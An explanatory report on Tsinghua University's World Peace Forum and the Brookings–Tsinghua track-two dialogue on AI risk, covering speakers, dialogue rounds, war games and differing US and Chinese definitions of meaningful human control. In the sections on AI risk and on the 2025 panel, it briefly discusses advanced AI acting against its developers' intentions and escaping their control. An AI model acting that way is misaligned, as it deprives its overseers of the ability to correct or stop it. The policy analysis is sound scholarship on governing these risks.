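# The World Peace Forum and Unofficial China–US Talks on AI Risk

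## The forum, its hosts and the idea of track-two talks

The World Peace Forum is a conference on international security that Tsinghua University, one of China's leading universities, holds in Beijing every summer. Its co-host is the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which conducts unofficial diplomacy and has close ties to the Chinese state. Former presidents and prime ministers, ambassadors, scholars and think-tank researchers attend, mostly to discuss wars, regional disputes and relations between the major powers. The forum has also covered artificial intelligence since at least 2019.

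The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at the same university, has held closed talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. Neither the conference nor these talks can bind a government. The Chinese and US governments have their own channel, which presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the two sides revived the official talks in 2026. The unofficial talks came first, but that alone does not show that they led to the official ones.

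### The forum since 2012

Tsinghua University held the first forum in July 2012. Its notice for the second meeting, *Upcoming 2013 World Peace Forum* (2013), calls it the first high-level international security forum organised by a Chinese institution and says it was meant as a platform for strategists from around the world to discuss threats and ways to cooperate against them. The notice also suggests that the organisers wanted to address foreigners' growing concern about how China would behave on security. They credited the first meeting with helping foreigners "more accurately understand China". *4 Takeaways From China's World Peace Forum* (Heidemann, Renz and Trigkas, 2014) attributes the idea for the forum to Yan Xuetong, a prominent Tsinghua scholar of international relations.

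Nearly 450 people, including seven former national leaders, attended the first opening ceremony. Xi Jinping, then China's vice president, gave the speech a few months before he became the Communist Party's leader. Senior Chinese leaders have regularly given the opening address since then. Vice President Wang Qishan gave it in 2019, and Vice President Han Zheng gave it in 2024 and 2026.

The rest of the format has changed little. After the opening, the forum holds plenary sessions, where a few prominent guests speak to all the attendees, and then panels on narrower subjects. The fourteenth forum, in July 2026, had four plenaries, one lunch dialogue and 21 panels, according to Tsinghua University's *14th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua*. At the first plenary, Yan questioned former foreign ministers of Pakistan, Jordan and Australia about peace in the Middle East. A draft programme for 2023,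 published by the newsletter writer Zichen (2023) in *Yan Xuetong on Blinken's China visit, Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, etc*, lists six panels at a time in a Beijing hotel, on subjects ranging from Latin America to supply chains. Outside organisations can co-host panels. The Asia Foundation (2018), an American non-profit, ran one with Tsinghua on the Korean peninsula.

The forum's size is harder to establish. Tsinghua University's press release *14th World Peace Forum Calls for International Security Cooperation in Global Peace* (2026) gives over 400 participants, with guests from more than 80 countries and more than 200 journalists. A year earlier, *13th World Peace Forum held in Beijing with focus on global security* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, gave more than 1,200 guests from 86 countries and regions. The forum probably did not lose two thirds of its guests in a year. Tsinghua's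 own news story puts attendance at the 2026 opening ceremony at about 400, so the lower figure may cover only that ceremony and the higher one everybody who took part over the three days.

### Track one, track two and the space between

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. In track-one talks, government officials meet each other and can make agreements that commit their states. The Geneva meeting on AI was track one. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

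Track-two talks bring together experts and former officials, none of whom can commit a government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, gives the Oslo Accords as its example. Unofficial discussions between Israelis and Palestinians turned into official negotiations, which produced the accords in 1993. Oslo is a favourable example, but track-two talks can be worth holding even if no agreement follows. They let each side hear how the other reasons, they can continue when official relations have broken down, and participants can try out an idea without their governments having to take responsibility for it.

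A middle category, track 1.5, brings serving officials together with outside experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one such meeting in Beijing in August 2026, where Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants including the Asia Society. In practice, people use these labels loosely. Heidemann and colleagues called the World Peace Forum a track 1.5 event, although its hosts call it non-governmental.

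American and Chinese experts may discuss the same subject on a forum panel and in a closed dialogue, but the two formats work very differently. The forum invites hundreds of people from dozens of countries and admits the press, though a few events are restricted. The 2023 draft marked a roundtable on China–India relations as by invitation and reserved one lunch for holders of certain coloured passes. For a closed dialogue, the organisers usually pick two delegations, one from each country.

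Panelists' remarks at the forum can appear in print under their names. PR Newswire's *Beyond Bilateral Rivalry* (2026) reported on a panel about China–US relations and quoted Thomas Fingar of Stanford University. Later that month *China Daily* published remarks from another panel as *Steering new dynamics in Asia-Pacific*, an article bylined to three of the panel's speakers (Fingar, Kim and Chen, 2026). Tsinghua also planned to livestream a 2022 session with the American and Russian ambassadors to China.

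Closed talks generally allow none of this. In a neighbouring field, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing between former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. The public got an agreed text and a list of the delegates, but no record of who argued what.

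The secrecy helps participants speak frankly, as an anecdote in DefenseScoop (2024), an American defence technology news site, illustrates. A senior official who took part in unofficial US–China talks on AI recalled that, during a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese counterpart proposed a 75% safety level. When the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was really acceptable, the Chinese participant asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. Anyone would be unlikely to say this on a livestreamed panel, and the Americans would probably have learned less from a prepared speech about responsible AI. But outsiders know only what the participants choose to release, and the participants have an interest in making the talks look worthwhile.

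### The institutions

Four organisations come up repeatedly, and three of them are Chinese.

CISS, the Chinese organiser of the dialogue with Brookings, was founded in November 2018. Its founding chair was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, according to China-US Focus' *Fu Ying*. Its director is Da Wei, a professor of international relations. The centre relies mainly on donations, according to CISS's *Support Us*.

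Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations is a separate body that dates back to 1997. According to On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes, it combines academic work with "a working relationship with government departments". Yan led it for years and is now its honorary president. Zichen names the institute as the forum's organiser, but the university's leaders hold the forum's formal posts. In 2026 Tsinghua's president, Li Luming, was its chairman, and Yang Bin, vice chancellor of the university council, was its secretary-general, a post Yan had held until at least 2023.

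CPIFA is much older than either. Zhou Enlai, the first premier of the People's Republic, proposed it in 1949 and served as its honorary president. It hosts foreign politicians, sends delegations abroad and runs its own track-two dialogues, which China calls people-to-people diplomacy. For instance, it invited the former French prime minister Edgar Faure to China to discuss establishing diplomatic relations between the two countries.

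Brookings, on the American side, is a private research institute whose scholars write on public policy and often move in and out of government. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the dialogue with Tsinghua as a valuable place to explore new issues before governments have settled their positions.

The forum and the dialogue share a university, and some people have links to both. Da chaired the 2026 panel at which Fingar spoke. Fu attended the 2019 forum, three months before the first round of talks with Brookings. Yan sits on one of the committees that CISS lists on its website. These documented overlaps are fairly weak evidence that the forum organises the dialogue or that ideas pass from one to the other, since people in the same field at the same university are likely to meet anyway.

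### How non-governmental the forum is

Li told the 2026 opening ceremony that the forum was China's "first high-level non-governmental international security forum". This is accurate in a limited sense, because a university organises the forum, no delegations negotiate there, and many of the best-known speakers have left office.

The organisers' own documents give reasons to doubt that the forum is independent of the state. Tsinghua University's *The Eighth World Peace Forum Held at Tsinghua*, from 2019, calls the forum non-governmental but says in the same sentence that it is "held under the approval of the State Council", China's cabinet. This alone proves little, since a government can permit a conference without choosing its speakers.

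The co-host's account of its work is stronger evidence. In its official history, CPIFA says it is guided by Xi Jinping Thought, the Party's official doctrine, and lists the World Peace Forum among the events it helps to run in order "to present China to foreign countries". Wang Chao, then its president, explained the reasoning at length in *People-to-People Diplomacy* (Wang, 2019). He writes that people-to-people diplomacy is a Communist Party initiative that supplements official diplomacy and must safeguard the national interest. On this understanding, "non-governmental" refers only to who takes part in the talks, which may still serve the purposes of the Party or the state.

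Officials also take part in the forum. In 2012 Yang Jiechi, then foreign minister, told the lunch meeting that Xi's opening remarks gave "important guidance to the Forum" (Yang, 2012, *A Strong Commitment to World Peace, Security and Development*). An assistant foreign minister and a vice minister of education attended the 2026 opening, where Han promoted China's plans for global AI governance in his speech.

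Still, not every panelist is a spokesman. In June 2023 Yan, then the forum's secretary-general, said at the press briefing for that year's forum that the war in Ukraine had brought China only harm, and that many people had attacked him for saying so the year before. Americans also speak at the forum, including Susan Thornton, a former acting assistant secretary of state, who spoke about China–US relations in 2024. According to Li (2024), *World Peace Forum calls for all countries to share responsibility*, in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, she said that the United States could not contain China and that she was optimistic about the long run, views her hosts would have welcomed. Much of the coverage of the panels comes from Chinese state media and from Tsinghua, so a sharper exchange could easily have gone unreported.

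The forum is probably best described as a university conference that the state approves of and uses. The vice president is stating Chinese policy when he speaks at the opening, while a professor on a panel that afternoon may well know the policy but is not stating it.

Much the same is true of the Chinese side of the closed dialogue. CISS's website says that the centre "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and a deputy Party secretary of the university heads its management committee. Chinese experts with those ties are less free to depart from the official line, but what American participants tell them is also more likely to reach an official who can use it.

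### Two kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" in these talks covers two dangers that have different causes and call for different remedies.

One risk is that military AI, meaning AI in weapons, targeting, intelligence or command, starts or widens a fight that neither government wanted. For example, a system for sorting radar tracks might label a patrol aircraft as an attacker, and an officer with a minute to decide might believe it and fire. The other side would see an unprovoked attack and retaliate. The system need not be very capable to cause this, since an error at a bad moment could be enough if it works too fast for anyone to check. Brookings gives the risk of unintended escalation as a reason both governments have wanted to keep talking even when relations were bad. The most commonly proposed remedy is human control, the principle that people, not machines, make and answer for decisions on the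 use of force.

The other danger comes from the most advanced AI systems, whether or not an army uses them. A terrorist or criminal group might use one to build a weapon or attack a power grid, or a system might act against its developers' intentions and they could not stop it. This could begin in a company's laboratory when no crisis is under way. Human control over weapons would do little to reduce this danger. Testing systems before release, guarding them against theft and warning other countries when something goes wrong are more relevant.

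Advanced AI is also hard to discuss safely. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes unofficial US–China talks on severe accidents and misuse as promising. But it says participants might spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses, or reveal what their own side's systems can do. An expert can defend the principle of human control without revealing anything about a particular weapon, but explaining how to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, for example, is riskier because the test itself may show what to look for.

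The two dangers can also combine. If a stolen or malfunctioning AI system broke into another country's military network, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack and respond in kind. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren warn of AI-enabled incidents of this sort and their destabilising effects. They want Washington and Beijing to set up a standing channel before a crisis, drawing on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such channels last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

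## What was said about AI at the forum, and by whom

The earliest known panels on AI date from July 2018, four months before Tsinghua founded CISS. Lora Saalman, an American researcher on Chinese security policy, spoke on three of them, all in Chinese. According to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* (2018), technical, political and economic experts debated what the spread of AI would mean for national development plans. Saalman thought the discussions were more than academic because figures such as Fu Ying, then a senior member of China's legislature, chaired them. She also saw China's work on a set of AI principles as an attempt to shape the technology and its norms abroad. The forum was advertised that year together with an academic conference on international relations, also run by Tsinghua. The institute's notice does not separate the two, so some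 of the three panels may have belonged to the conference.

### 2019 and 2020

On 9 July 2019 CISS ran a session at the forum called "Artificial Intelligence: Technology and Governance", chaired by Fu. According to CISS (2019), sixteen experts joined its two rounds of panel discussion. The foreign experts were an unusually strong group.

Fu argued that the risks of AI cross borders, so countries should work out rules through dialogue. She added that China was already ahead, citing two sets of AI principles that Chinese bodies had just published. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had helped draft one set, wanted China to share its own philosophy of AI with the world. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, thought the discussion valuable but warned against writing policies too early. He pointed out that even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players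 at Go, could win only at a single task within fixed limits.

Several of the foreign speakers discussed weapons. Saalman, by then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said that AI could make a crisis safer by improving early warning and reconnaissance, but that the same techniques could also improve missiles and non-strategic nuclear weapons, widen the gap between stronger and weaker forces, and feed an arms race. Tom Stefanick of Brookings expected AI to leave most military systems unchanged for the foreseeable future, and thought that continued cooperation on basic research would prevent a large gap in military strength. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for human control, saying that the human brain is the most advanced cognitive system there is.

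Stefanick's forecast has held up poorly. Six years later Xinhua (2025), reporting on the same forum, described AI that finds and tracks combatants and locks onto targets as already in use. Scharre's conclusion that people should decide has held up better than his reason, that they think better than machines, because that reason weakens as machines improve. Speakers at the 2025 forum relied mostly on a different argument, that only a person can be held responsible for a killing, which doesn't depend on how capable the systems are.

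Other Americans raised more general points. Gregory Allen, formerly of Scharre's think tank, compared AI to electricity, which caused many fires and accidents until engineers worked steadily to make it safe. Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation, which does much research for the US military, said hackers were the biggest problem and people seldom discussed them. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme at an international engineers' association, wanted experts from many countries to write technical standards together, and Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, spoke about how to put such standards into practice. Two Tsinghua students then presented a CISS survey, which found young Chinese people more concerned about jobs and personal data than about weapons.

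The pandemic moved the 2020 meeting online. On 16 June CISS and another Tsinghua body, the Institute for AI International Governance, held a session on "AI in the Post-Pandemic Era". Three of its five keynote speakers worked at American universities, according to CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020). One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, made three proposals:

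- people should always know whether they are talking to a machine;
- machines should never make the decision to kill a person;
- countries should avoid an arms race in strong AI, roughly meaning systems with general abilities like those of humans.

Russell addressed both military AI and the dangers of very advanced systems, which few other speakers at the forum have done. Wallach warned that accidents would follow as people handed more tasks to complex systems. Max Tegmark of MIT praised China's stated commitment to a shared future for mankind and called for global cooperation. Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute, said China and the United States should work together on AI while competing in a healthy way. Journalists and audience members then asked about AI in China–US relations and in arms control.

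Fu chaired a separate panel on China–US relations the next day, with Susan Shirk, a former American diplomat, among the speakers. Tsinghua University's *WPF special video conference concludes with call to deepen cooperation* does not mention AI in its account of the panel. The closest remark it reports is from Wang Jisi of Peking University, who said the two countries must maintain some technological engagement.

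### 2021 to 2024

There is little record of what was said about AI at the forum over the next four years. Xinhua's *9th World Peace Forum opens in Beijing* (2021) lists AI among that year's topics but names no session or speaker. At a press briefing a week earlier, the organisers had highlighted China–US relations, China–India relations and counterterrorism, according to Global Times' *9th World Peace Forum to be held on July 2-4* (2021). It is unclear whether the 2022 forum had a session on AI.

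For 3 July 2023, a little over seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the organisers planned a panel called "The GPT Moment and Artificial Intelligence Security". Zichen published the draft programme in *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize*. It scheduled the panel for nine in the morning, at the same time as the one on China–US relations. The draft lists no speakers for the AI panel or for an afternoon panel on security in the digital space. Yan's speech at that year's press briefing was about digital technology, but he discussed chips, data and cyberattacks rather than AI. He argued that China and the United States now compete more over technical advantage, especially in chips, than over ideology.

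Coverage of the 2024 forum is about wars and territorial disputes. *Joint contribution to global security governance urged at Peace Forum* (Wu, 2024) covers speakers on Ukraine, Gaza, NATO and the South China Sea, but none on AI, although Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI less than two months earlier. The forum may still have held a panel on AI, since journalists write up only a few of its panels.

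No published account of the forum gives a named speaker's argument about AI from the years when China and the United States agreed to official talks and first held them. This makes it hard to credit the forum with much influence on those talks.

### The 2025 panel with the Red Cross

Xinhua counted two AI panels at the thirteenth forum, in July 2025. One dealt with risks and regulation. The other, "Challenges and Opportunities of the Use of AI in Armed Conflict", took place on 4 July. Balthasar Staehelin of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) chaired it, and just over 50 people attended.

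The two fullest accounts of that panel disagree on basic facts. ICRC's *China* (2025) names Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations as the co-host, while CISS (2025) names itself. The ICRC is probably right, since even the CISS account says a vice dean of the institute gave the welcome. The ICRC and Xinhua accounts give the forum's theme as "Advancing Global Peace and Prosperity", which Beijing Review (2025) confirms, but CISS gives a different one. CISS also lists Zeng Yi as director of the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan heads, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). Zeng is the founding head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as his biography in Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi* confirms. CISS still provides the longest summary of the arguments, and some of what follows relies on it alone.

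Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, focused on how military AI could start or widen a war. Besides the loss of time to check a decision, she pointed to systems that fail in surroundings they were not built for and may choose the wrong target. If a drone does this, she said, it is very hard to say whether the programmer, the commander or the machine is responsible. She added that many systems are black boxes, whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so lawyers cannot easily check them either. She also worried that a few countries might monopolise the technology and set off an arms race. She proposed fairly general remedies, namely inclusive international rules and more public awareness of the risks. She doubted that they would come soon, because geopolitical tension was delaying even a minimal consensus and governments had paid little attention to scientists' initiatives on military AI.

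Gregory Gordon, an American legal scholar at Peking University, assessed autonomous weapons against three principles of the law of war. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and Gordon said that flawed algorithms could fail to do this on a confusing battlefield. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Gordon warned that a strike that is lawful on ten-minute-old data may not be lawful if a street has since filled with people. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians. Gordon thought that existing law could not deal with these problems, and he wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons and strict rules for partly autonomous ones.

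Bruno Angelet, Belgium's ambassador to China, also wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. He said AI had not yet directly caused more wars, but its use in intelligence and logistics might make it politically easier to enter one. He presented the European Union's approach as a model and proposed that the EU, China and the United States cooperate on standards. According to CISS, he described a European ban on autonomous weapons, but the EU's AI Act contains no such ban and exempts systems used only for military purposes. The Red Cross account, in which he argued that the Act's human-centred approach must extend to military AI, is more consistent with the law.

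Angelet's defence of human responsibility was also less strict than it sounds. He said that the person who decides to let a system make decisions is accountable: "There is no stone or computer that will be accountable." This would allow a commander to switch on a weapon that chooses its own targets, provided the commander answers for the result. The Red Cross goes further, asking for meaningful human control and judgment whenever states use AI in life-and-death decisions. Two governments could both endorse human control and still disagree about whether a particular weapon satisfies it.

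Zeng agreed that responsibility always lies with people, but he described two ways they might lose control. The operator of a drone swarm may have more to follow than a human mind can manage, and large language models might develop on their own beyond the limits their makers had set. He criticised the spread of drone swarms and similar military technology into civilian markets, and argued that Europe's broad legislation and China's rules for particular sectors could complement each other. He also called AI a mirror of human responsibility, and warned that if people kept making irrational decisions, a superintelligence might eventually have to control them. The Red Cross account mentions "a refreshing idea" about AI one day preventing people from using technology irresponsibly in war, without saying whose it was. This may have been Zeng's point, in which case his hosts mistook his warning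 for a hopeful suggestion.

Mauro Vignati, the Red Cross's adviser on digital technologies of warfare, was the most interested in what AI could do for victims. It can help find missing people, map patterns of violence and direct supplies, though each use puts personal data at risk. He warned that generative AI could make efforts to manipulate people's beliefs in wartime more effective, and that autonomous software could damage energy and water systems.

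There is little record of what was said at the panel on regulation. Christian Bessiere, a French computer scientist who probably spoke there, grouped the risks as economic, cultural, military, and those arising from the opacity of the systems. He feared that heavy oversight would stifle innovation and preferred an independent, non-profit international body to guide regulators. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, saw geopolitical tension as the greatest threat to cooperation and wanted every country to have a say.

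### The 2026 forum

Vice President Han Zheng discussed AI in the opening speech on 3 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China to promote forging of widely-accepted global AI governance system* (2026), he said that China would use the World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance to work towards a global system based on broad consensus. He repeated the people-centred language of China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The published summary contains nothing about weapons or talks with Washington.

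None of the four plenaries was about AI. PR Newswire (2026) carried a release the next day that lists AI in armed conflict among the forum's subjects but gives no session title or speakers, so it is impossible to say whether the arguments had changed since the Red Cross panel. CISS held a separate seminar on managing the risks of military AI on 1 July, the day before the forum began. The participants included China's Academy of Military Sciences and the UN's disarmament research institute, according to CISS (2026).

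The panel on China–US relations that Da Wei chaired touched on AI only in passing. According to PR Newswire (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and Yu Tiejun of Peking University welcomed the two presidents' new formula, "constructive strategic stability". They thought it favoured dialogue and cooperation in several fields, and named four, including AI. Clifford Kupchan of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, replied that recent progress had been about guardrails and preventing conflict, while the two economies continued to separate. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that Beijing stresses cooperation and Washington stresses managing risk. Kupchan's and Sun's remarks bear on what the two governments could agree about AI, but neither speaker is reported to have made that connection. Thomas Fingar's reported comments were about the influence of third countries.

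### Links to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Three people who spoke at or chaired sessions of the forum also had documented parts in the closed dialogue or its public presentations.

| Person | At the forum | In or around the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Chaired AI sessions in 2018 and 2019, and the China–US panel in 2020 | Led it with John Allen from October 2019 |
| Xiao Qian | Spoke on AI in armed conflict in 2025 | Moderated the presentation of its first results in December 2020 |
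| Tom Stefanick | Spoke on military AI in 2019 | Member of the project by December 2020 |

Xiao also appeared with Ryan Hass, who had led the American team, at a public Brookings event on China and AI that January (Brookings, 2025).

The organisations overlap as well. CISS ran the forum's AI sessions in 2019 and 2020, so the same centre was convening public and private conversations about AI at the same time. In 2020 it also described itself as the organiser of the whole forum, though Zichen names the Institute of International Relations. The strongest hint of a link is the 2019 session, held shortly before the dialogue began. Fu chaired a discussion of military AI, and the speakers' list included Stefanick, who worked on military technology at Brookings. The session may have been a rehearsal for the dialogue, but Stefanick would have been an obvious choice for both.

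Americans were much more prominent in the 2019 and 2020 AI sessions than in the 2025 session, when Gordon, who works at a Chinese university, was the only American on the Red Cross panel. No serving American official appears in any account of these sessions. By 2025, Americans who wanted to discuss military AI with Chinese experts could also do so elsewhere, including in the dialogue.

John Allen, the retired general who was president of Brookings when the dialogue began, has no documented appearance at the World Peace Forum. The Allen who spoke there in 2019 was Gregory Allen. John Allen did speak at Tsinghua in October 2017, but at an event of the Brookings-Tsinghua Center, a joint policy centre at the university (Brookings, *Major powers and global governance*, 2017). In December 2020 he and Fu gave the keynotes when the dialogue's teams presented their first results at the International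 AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, another Tsinghua conference (CISS, 2020). His documented role is in the dialogue, which he and Fu had led since October 2019, as the South China Morning Post reported.

None of the first five rounds took place at the World Peace Forum. According to CISS (2021), they were held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020, and online in October 2020, April 2021 and October 2021. The Munich round fell on the opening day of the Munich Security Conference, so the organisers may have been willing to attach a meeting to a larger event. There is no documented case of them publicising the dialogue at the World Peace Forum.

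The forum does share panels with other bilateral talks. In 2021 it held a joint panel with a China–India roundtable. The Institute of Chinese Studies' *Joint Panel at the 9th World Peace Forum* (2021) advertised it in advance under both names. The same arrangement was available to Brookings and CISS if they had wanted it. Members of the two teams may still have met privately around the forum, which would leave no public record.

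## How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works and what it has produced

The only documented link between the World Peace Forum and the origin of the closed dialogue is Xiao Qian's recollection that, after the forum's AI session in July 2019, Brookings asked Fu Ying whether American and Chinese experts could hold talks on AI and national security. They held the first round three months later. Xiao gave this account more than five years afterwards, in Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Two other founders remember earlier beginnings. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, dated it to "2018 or so". Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose foundation helps fund it, traced it to a conversation with a senior leader he did not name. These accounts are compatible if Brookings was already looking for a Chinese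 partner and found one at the forum.

Meserole feared each country would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, until they drifted into a war neither wanted. The two governments were barely talking about it. He thought rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and then spread, and he hoped rules on AI might do the same.

### Who pays and who takes part

Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, named CISS, Brookings, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the organisers. The last two, a Los Angeles think tank and Forrest's foundation, provided the money, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024). Minderoo may since have become the main funder. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names it as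 the supporter, and Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, said at the webinar that the dialogue would not be possible without it.

John Allen, who had led the American side from the start, left Brookings in 2022, and Kahl later took over. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy until July 2023, and in January 2025 he said he had headed the delegation "for the past couple of years", so he probably began in the second half of 2023. It is unclear who led the delegation in between, but Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, is the most likely candidate.

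The American team mixes former officials with academics. It has included Meserole, who went on to run an industry body for the leading AI companies; Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution; and David Edelman, a former official now at MIT. Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 experts on the Chinese side, who also meet occasionally among themselves.

Some of the Chinese experts have military ties. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 people who worked on the Chinese glossary. Two were at the military's National University of Defense Technology, and two were retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University. The American glossary acknowledges its experts but does not name them, so the Chinese side has been more open in this respect.

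### Fourteen rounds

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, counted 14 rounds of the dialogue by June 2026. The organisers have given dates for at least 11 of them.

| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing | Limits on AI weapons |
| 2 | February 2020 | Munich | Limits on AI weapons |
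| 3 | October 2020 | Online | Limits on AI weapons |
| 4 and 5 | April and October 2021 | Online | – |
| 6 to 8 | Between October 2021 and February 2024 | – | – |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms, scenarios, AI governance |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Risks from advanced AI |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
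| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Ranking risks, loss of control |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors |

In April 2024 Brookings wrote that the two sides had met regularly "in neutral countries". That description is wrong about the first round, which Fu and Allen place in Beijing, but it fits every later in-person round whose location is known. "Neutral" here can only mean outside China and the United States, since Germany and Italy are American allies.

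Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers need to meet online or in third countries, where they can disagree openly. Otherwise, she writes, they may fear that joining a technical discussion will make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

The meetings have grown and now cover a wider range of subjects. The first three lasted a day each and dealt with weapons. The Venice meeting drew more than 30 people and opened with a session on advanced AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The fourteenth round drew more than 40, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

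### What happens in the room

The teams agreed at the start to keep the discussions and findings confidential, and they did so for about 14 months, though Meserole remembered it as a few years. He thought the privacy took pressure off the participants. He also credited the dinners and side conversations at the first two rounds, because people who had met in person found it easier to continue by video when the pandemic came.

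Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos were those on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China is rushing ahead without understanding these failures, they have a reason to cut corners, and so do Chinese planners who believe the same of the United States. A memo showing that the other side's experts understand the dangers weakens that reason, though those experts may have little say in what their armed forces buy.

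Schneider introduced scenarios, which at first were short hypothetical cases. When the teams later met in person, they played war games in mixed groups of Americans and Chinese. In one kind of game, an AI system makes a mistake during a conventional war and the players have to stop the fighting from spreading. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices revealed what each feared most.

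The games are a clever way to get people away from their prepared positions. But Schneider designed them to bring out dangers that both countries share, so it is not very surprising that the players found some. A game about a deliberate attack, in which one side gains from moving faster than the other, might have gone worse. Schneider said the games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions, but she gave no examples.

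### What Allen and Fu proposed

Allen and Fu ended the silence in December 2020 with a joint article in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. The article consists of two essays whose proposals only partly overlap.

Fu thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was out of reach and their spread "all but inevitable", so she wanted countries to bring such weapons into line with existing international law and limit the damage a strike can do. She also wanted standards for the data armies use to train them, because an enemy could contaminate the data and mislead commanders about what they were seeing. Her most specific idea was a Chinese proposal to grade weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Governments could then decide how much human involvement each level requires. She called for official talks between the two countries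 and, in a speech that week, also proposed an international committee to work out norms, Zheng reported in *China-US relations*.

Allen said the teams had discussed whether some targets, or whole regions, should be off limits to AI weapons, and whether countries should agree not to tamper with training data in ways that make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones. He reported that both teams wanted more testing and more research on AI whose decisions people can understand. They also agreed that AI weapons must comply with the law of war, that "appropriate human oversight or control" must apply, and that the talks should continue. Allen urged haste, arguing that armies would be less willing to give up AI once they had paid for it and built their plans around it.

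Allen did not mention the five levels, so it is unclear whether the Americans liked them. The word "appropriate" left the hardest question open, since an army could call almost any arrangement appropriate. The glossaries were partly an attempt to deal with this problem.

### The parallel glossaries

By 2024 each side was writing its own glossary. The two teams never agreed on shared definitions, though Forrest called the result a common glossary. Xiao said the teams took encouragement from the five main nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The AI teams set themselves the easier task of showing where their definitions differ.

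The first versions of the glossary came out in 2024, and the Americans added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The teams also discussed which terms to choose. At the twelfth round they put forward 20 terms about AI risks, and each team then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). None of the definitions is official.

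"Meaningful human control" shows how much a shared phrase can hide. The American definition has three conditions:

- the operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful;
- the designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have proper training.

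The Chinese glossary describes the phrase as a term from scholars' papers, not an official military one. It defines it as human confirmation at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before the strike, so that the weapon doesn't rely only on its own sensors and predictions.

The American and Chinese definitions of meaningful human control would each permit something that the other rules out. Suppose an officer launches a drone that circles an area for an hour and attacks any enemy radar it detects. She knows there are no civilians nearby, and engineers have tested the drone thoroughly. This could meet the American definition because she made an informed decision at launch, but it probably would not meet the Chinese one, since nobody confirms the particular radar before the drone strikes. Now suppose another system shows an officer a target and gives him two seconds to press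 a button. This meets the Chinese requirement that a human confirm the strike, but it does not meet the American definition because he has no time to judge whether the strike is lawful.

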